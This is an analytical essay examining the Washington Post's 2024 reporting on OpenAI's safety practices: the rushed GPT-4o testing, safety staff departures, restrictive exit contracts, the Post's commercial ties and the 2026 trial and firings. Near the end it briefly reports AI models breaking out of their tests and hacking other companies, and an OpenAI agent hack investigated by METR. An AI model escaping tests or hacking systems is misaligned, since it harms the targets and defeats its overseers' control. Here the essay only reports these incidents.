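- whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release;
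- whether it would give US government agencies its next foundation model to test before deployment;
- whether it planned to publish assessments of the effects of models it had already released;
- how it planned to meet the White House commitments.

The senators cited the Post's 12 July story in a footnote to the question about independent experts. But they did not ask how long OpenAI had tested GPT-4o or would test the next model, so OpenAI could answer every question without giving a number of days.

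The Post obtained the letter and reported on it in *Senators demand OpenAI detail efforts to make its AI safe*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Senators Have Demanded OpenAI Discuss Its Safety Efforts*, the Post presented the letter as following employees' warnings about the rushed tests. The warnings were only part of the background, since the senators opened by citing five news reports (two from the Post, two from the New York Times and one from Vox) and their questions went well beyond GPT-4o.

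Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI on 31 July. According to NDTV, he wrote that the company was committed to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process" and that a new safety and security committee was reviewing its practices. He also said OpenAI would keep its promise on computing resources. Altman said the next day that the promise covered safety work across the whole company, and that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next foundation model.

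In his reply, Kwon also said that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 external experts about GPT-4o's risks, according to the Post story carried by the Press Herald. That figure matches the number of red teamers in the system card. But the red teamers worked over months, separately from the preparedness evaluations that the team had squeezed into a week, so their work does not address the complaint by the Post's sources that those evaluations were rushed.

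The same August story covered Grassley's letter about OpenAI's contracts. Grassley wrote that, according to the Post's article, the rushed testing had "prompted several current and former OpenAI employees to speak out". In the July story, the reporters mentioned the employees' dismay and then the June open letter, but did not say that the tests caused anyone to sign it.

Warren and Trahan asked more directly about the process in their letter of 8 August, the same date as the GPT-4o system card. They asked whether OpenAI had changed its safety reviews since the rushed tests and an earlier incident, when Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India in 2022 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. The India incident was arguably the more serious lapse, because the model reached users without approval, whereas OpenAI completed its tests of GPT-4o before launch.

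They asked for a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols, and for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule them. They also asked how the "Deployment Safety Board" Kwon had mentioned would decide on the most capable models, and whether the government institute could delay a release. They set a deadline of 22 August.

### Testing time since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, so directors with authority over the chief executive would hear about them. The change did not guarantee testers more time.

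Evaluators seem to have been given less time since then. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving them only days to test new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identified the model then being tested as o3 and said that people involved had described less thorough tests and insufficient resources. OpenAI called this description unfair and said its safety practices remained rigorous.

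The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the decline. OpenAI released that model before it had a preparedness framework, so the six months cannot have covered the same set of tests as GPT-4o's single week. Held's statement in July 2024 that the company would allow more time is a more telling comparison. If the Financial Times' sources were right, the schedule used for GPT-4o had become normal within a year, although the preparedness representative never wanted to repeat it.

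OpenAI was also sometimes late to publish reports on its models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* noted that the company launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025, before publishing the tool's safety report.

OpenAI revised the preparedness framework that April. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Persuasion had been the only category in which GPT-4o rated above low. Under the new rules, a model with the same results would presumably have had no rating above low.

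The revision also left open how much testing OpenAI owed the public. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that the revised framework requests evaluations but does not strictly require any. The paper also finds that the framework lets the chief executive decide who carries out the evaluations, what resources they get and whether they happen at all.

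By 2026 OpenAI was describing a firmer rule for its Astra model, which had to go through "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" before the company deployed it more broadly among its own staff. The gate comes earlier than the tests the Post wrote about, which took place just before a public launch, and would make a test harder to skip. But OpenAI did not say how long the evaluation took.

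## How the Post portrayed OpenAI's safety culture

A company's safety culture is how far its habits and incentives put safety first when safety conflicts with other goals. In 2024, outsiders couldn't see how OpenAI's leaders made launch decisions, so they had to rely on resignations, departing employees' statements, leaked contracts, and insiders' accounts of test schedules. This evidence probably leans towards bad news, because employees rarely contact reporters when a safety team gets the time it wants.

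The Post's stories that summer add up to an argument, although the reporters never set it out in one place:

- people whom OpenAI had hired to work on safety left;
- they left because the company's leaders put products first;
- their contracts discouraged them from saying so;
- OpenAI hurried the safety tests of GPT-4o;
- OpenAI was therefore putting profit before safety.

The reporters presented the conclusion as other people's view rather than their own. In June, Verma and Tiku attributed it to "some employees". On 12 July, in the story the Sun Journal carried, they wrote that leaders such as Altman "have been accused of prioritizing commercial interests over public safety", without naming the accusers. The next day they mentioned "concerns" that OpenAI was "putting profit before safety".

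There is good evidence for the departures, the contracts and the hurried tests, but much weaker evidence for the claims about motive. Leike had complained about "shiny products", which is not quite the same as complaining about profit, because a company might rush products out to stay ahead of its rivals or to pay for research it thinks will benefit everyone. Altman testified in 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The Post's 2024 stories contain no evidence that could distinguish between these motives.

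### Why the safety staff left

Leike and Kokotajlo gave their reasons publicly, so the Post had direct testimony for those two. Extending their reasons to other people takes a further argument, which a law professor made that May. In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, Salib (2024) reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk to work, because it had the leading models to study, talented colleagues and a great deal of money. If such people left anyway, he argued, OpenAI must have abandoned its support for their work.

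Salib also considered whether safety research had become obsolete and the team's leaders were trying to stay relevant. He rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. That seems right. But his main argument depends on the departures being a sacrifice, and neither man had to give up on the problem to leave. Leike went on to do similar work at Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company.

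Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Altman also gave him a reason to leave, and the Post's 12 July story mentioned his vote against Altman, his quick change of heart and his absence from the company since. Salib thought that the later resignations made it harder to dismiss the board fight as ordinary corporate politics. Leike's resignation supports that view, because he stayed for six months after the fight and then complained about compute. Sutskever's adds little support, since he may have left because the attempt failed.

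OpenAI's decision to break up the Superalignment team may also have been less unusual than it looked. Google and Meta had reorganised their safety and responsibility teams in a similar way, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The companies argued that safety work does more good when it is spread across a company than when it is kept in a separate team. Critics answered that a dedicated team can more easily get resources and influence decisions. OpenAI said that it had begun integrating the team's work "weeks ago". If so, the resignations can't have started the change and may partly have been a response to it. The similar reorganisations at Google and Meta don't show that the decision was a good one, because all three companies were competing to release products and the same pressure could have led to all three reorganisations.

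OpenAI's leaders and its safety staff may also have disagreed in good faith about how near the danger was. De Vynck and colleagues reported Sutskever's 2023 podcast remark that data centres "much smarter than people" could exist within five to ten years. Someone who believed that would have seen a shortage of compute in 2024 as an emergency. A manager who expected such systems much later could reasonably have preferred to devote the compute to models that people were about to use.

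Salib replied that OpenAI had described its work as an existential threat ten months earlier, so disbanding the team was "wildly irresponsible" whatever the company had learned since. This is a strong reply because OpenAI had chosen the four-year timetable itself. But it shows only that OpenAI departed from its stated view of the risk, not whether its leaders did so for money or because they had changed their minds.

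### Why silence is hard to interpret

Departing employees who signed OpenAI's exit agreement to keep their equity could not criticise the company, so outsiders could not tell from their silence whether they were contented or disillusioned. OpenAI therefore could not fairly treat the small number of public critics as a sign that most leavers were satisfied, nor could its critics count the quiet ones as allies.

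Public criticism was more informative because it could cost the critic money. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to speak freely, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. But people willing to give up that much are likely to be the unhappiest, so their views may not be typical. Silence became a little easier to interpret once OpenAI released most former staff from the nondisparagement clauses, though many still depended on the company to arrange any sale of their units.

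The contracts are also poor evidence that OpenAI's culture had *changed*. Kwon dated the clawback provision to 2019, three years before ChatGPT. If he was right, OpenAI was already threatening departing employees' equity before it had a popular product to rush out.

### The Post's wording

The Post nevertheless presented the story as one of decline. In the 12 July story, the reporters called the alleged focus on commerce "a stark departure from the company's roots as an altruistic nonprofit", and they used "altruistic" again a day later. This fairly describes how OpenAI presented itself in 2015, but by 2024 it had spent more years with a for-profit arm than without one. The Post had explained the 2019 restructuring in November 2023 but left it out of both July stories, which makes the shift look more abrupt than it was.

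The Post also wrote that the hurried tests shed light on OpenAI's "changing culture". Showing a change requires an earlier case to compare with GPT-4o, but the same story described GPT-4o as the company's first big chance to apply its new testing framework. The tests are better evidence of OpenAI's culture in the spring of 2024 than of how that culture had changed.

The Post also oddly called the June open letter "cryptic". The letter made four clear demands, which two of the three reporters had summarised a month earlier. The reporters may have meant that the signatories were vague about what they had seen at work. But the word comes directly after a sentence about employees' dismay over the GPT-4o tests, so a reader could easily assume the letter was really about those tests.

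The Post made a stronger case for its other theme, that the US government was relying on AI companies to police themselves, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Andrew Strait told the reporters that letting companies set their own safety standards was inherently risky. A White House spokeswoman, Robyn Patterson, said only that President Biden "expects they will meet" their voluntary commitments. On 13 July the reporters wrote that AI companies operated largely "in a legal vacuum" and that policymakers needed whistleblowers to help them write new rules. If so, OpenAI's internal habits mattered a great deal even if its leaders meant well.

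The Post did not consistently tell readers that experts dispute the larger dangers. On 12 July it wrote that many AI researchers consider existential risks speculative and a distraction from more pressing harms, and it attributed the popularity of the idea of catastrophic risk to "an influential faction". The stories of 4 June and 13 July both open with grave risks to humanity and have no comparable caveat, though the June story calls AGI a "hotly contested term". The omission matters less than it might seem, because someone who doubts that AI could cause human extinction could still want OpenAI to check properly whether its model helped people build bioweapons.

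Editing turned the June story from one about the AI industry into one mainly about OpenAI. In the Spokesman-Review's copy, OpenAI first appears in a list with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the employees ask companies to "commit to being more transparent". In the revised copy that Stars and Stripes printed, OpenAI appears in the first sentence, the employees want "sweeping changes", and a new paragraph explains that, with so little regulation, accountability rests on company insiders. The facts are the same in both versions, and both include a paragraph on OpenAI's "staff exodus", which fits the revised emphasis.

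The Washington Post's 13 July headline, *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), was riskier because it left the attribution until the last two words and because "stopped" went further than the article. The whistleblowers said in the article that the agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns, but nobody described a specific warning that a contract had prevented.

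### Anonymous sources and OpenAI's denials

The July stories relied heavily on anonymous sources, including the preparedness team's representative as well as OpenAI's critics. The critics usually cited fear of retaliation. That is a normal and often good reason to grant anonymity, but the fear is also part of the Post's picture of OpenAI, and readers have to take it on trust from people they can't identify.

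The Post gave OpenAI a fair amount of space to reply. In the Sun Journal copy of the 12 July story, nine of the 28 paragraphs give the account of the preparedness representative or the spokesperson Lindsey Held. However, the first 13 paragraphs present the accusation without any defence. The representative's firmest denial, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]", is in the final paragraph.

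When the reporters summarised their GPT-4o story a day later, on 13 July, they repeated Held's statement that OpenAI had not cut corners but left out the representative's view that a week had been enough. They also wrote that OpenAI had "rushed out" the model, which is a broader charge than rushing its tests. Many more people probably saw a summary like this than read all 28 paragraphs of the original story.

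### What the Post had reported in 2023

The Post had been less sympathetic to safety advocates the previous year. On 18 November 2023, the day after Altman's removal, De Vynck and colleagues wrote of "a near-religious movement to prevent AI from advancing beyond human control". They described Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted Altman out, partly by their links to that movement and its funding. They noted that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, had put $30 million into OpenAI to gain a board seat and influence the company. They also quoted the investor Ron Conway calling the board's decision a "coup".

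By the summer of 2024, the Post mostly portrayed people with similar worries as employees warning the public at some risk to themselves. This probably reflects intervening events more than a change in the paper's views. Safety advocates had held power in November 2023 and used it without explaining themselves, but by June they had lost it.

In December 2023 the Post revised its account of why OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Leaders Warned of Abusive Behavior before Sam Altman's Firing* (2023) credits Nitasha Tiku with the story, and Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* quotes it at length. Two people familiar with the board's thinking told Tiku that a few senior leaders had complained that Altman was psychologically abusive and pitted employees against each other. Tiku wrote that the firing, "initially cast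 as a clash over the safe development of artificial intelligence", came at least partly from a sense that the board could not oversee him.

The Post's own reporting suggests that the board fight was not simply a contest between safety and profit. But the complaints about Altman do bear on safety culture, because someone who finds a problem with a model has to tell a manager, who may have to tell the chief executive that a launch should wait. According to Tiku's sources, several employees said they feared retaliation from Altman, and one said Altman had turned hostile after receiving critical feedback. In May 2024, Toner also described "how scared people are to go against Sam", Quartz reported.

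Tiku's sources were close to the board, which had just fired Altman and needed to justify it. More than 95% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter demanding his return. The Post added that people identified as current employees had described intense peer pressure to sign, so the letter is weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than the number of signatures suggests.

By June 2024 the Post had shortened this account to one sentence, saying that senior leaders had "raised fears about retaliation". In the passages of the December story that Slashdot quoted, senior leaders complained of abuse, while "several employees" feared retaliation. The groups may have overlapped, but the shorter version makes it sound as if the fear reached higher in the company than the December story had shown.

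### Vox, Fortune and Axios

Other outlets focused on different issues. Vox published the contracts and the signatures on them, so readers could check its central claim. Axios treated the end of the Superalignment team as part of a trend and concluded that people who wanted to slow AI development were "in retreat across the AI industry". Fortune focused more on whether Altman was trustworthy. In late May it grouped Toner's and Leike's accusations with a complaint from the actress Scarlett Johansson, who suspected OpenAI of using her voice in part for ChatGPT after she had refused permission, which OpenAI disputed. The episode is relevant to the company's honesty but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

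Kahn's reporting in Fortune also provided the evidence that best fits the definition of safety culture. He reported that the Superalignment team never received the compute it was promised. A budget forces leaders to choose between safety and other goals, and Kahn's sources described many such choices over months, while the Post covered a single launch. The Post's June and July stories did not mention the compute pledge, so they left out some of the strongest evidence for their portrayal of OpenAI. But only the Post showed how a safety procedure worked under a deadline, and it found someone involved who was willing to defend the process.

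### Ownership and commercial ties

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the Post. Amazon began investing in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, in the third quarter of 2023, according to the Miami Herald. So when the Post published its stories of 4 June and 12 July 2024, its owner had an indirect financial interest in a competitor that had already hired Leike. Both stories name Anthropic, but neither mentions Bezos or Amazon's investment, though a sentence of disclosure would have been sensible. Amazon later told Fortune (2026) that its $8 billion investment was worth more than $70 billion.

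Bezos's interests are now mixed. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion and adding the rest when certain conditions were met.

The Post also has its own agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced on 22 April 2025 that ChatGPT would show summaries, quotations and links from the Post's articles in answer to relevant questions. Digiday observed that the announcement was about displaying articles, whereas OpenAI's earlier deals with Axel Springer and Time had explicitly covered training its models on their content. The agreement came nine months after the July stories, so it can't explain them. More than 20 other publishers had similar partnerships. The Verge's *The Washington Post will now let ChatGPT summarize its articles* noted that they included Vox Media, the owner of Vox.

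Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* called the deal unsurprising given Amazon's AI investments and Bezos's decision in February 2025 to devote the opinion pages to personal liberties and free markets. This explanation is speculation about a business decision, and the change to the opinion pages is little evidence about the newsroom.

There appears to be no evidence that any of these ties affected the Post's reporting on OpenAI. Convincing evidence might be a reporter's account of interference, or a run of noticeably gentler stories after April 2025. At least one later story is evidence against such an effect. In August 2026 the Post reported on AI models that had broken out of their tests and hacked other companies, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. The article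 harshly criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic, quoted Toner saying that the companies were moving too fast "to do things well", and disclosed the Post's partnership with OpenAI. One critical article can't rule out subtler effects, such as stories that nobody pursued.

### The 2026 trial and firings

The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in the spring of 2026 produced some new evidence about 2023 and 2024, which can help in judging the Post's portrayal. Later events are a poor guide to those years, because by 2026 OpenAI had different models, safety leaders and rules, and it could have become careless later without having been careless before.

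Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, claimed that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team. According to Piedmont Exedra, Campbell testified that the company's focus had shifted from research toward commercial products while she was there. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. McCauley said in a recorded deposition that the board had doubted that it could trust what Altman told it, and had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty.

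Their testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation because both women gave their names and spoke under oath. It also closely matches the Post's reporting. But McCauley had voted to remove Altman, and her testimony may not be independent of the December 2023 story, whose sources knew the board's thinking. Musk, whose side chose the witnesses, ran a competing AI company.

The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had neglected safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury then found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, DW reported. The Post followed the trial, and De Vynck, who had covered Altman's removal in 2023, discussed the verdict on PBS.

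The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 is much weaker evidence about 2024. The Wall Street Journal, not the Post, reported it first. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator the company had brought in to investigate a hack by its AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni said they had been "fired for prioritizing safety" over OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI denied this and accused all three of mishandling sensitive information, but gave few details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

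Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, noted that a company could have good reasons to protect such information. Nolan also quoted Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, who said that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise concerns inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press.

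One part of the dispute complicates the picture from 2024. Chan reported that the three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's handling of their dismissals had chilled a culture that encouraged people to speak freely and disagree openly about safety. If OpenAI had such a culture until that autumn, it can't simply have been silencing its safety staff since Leike left.
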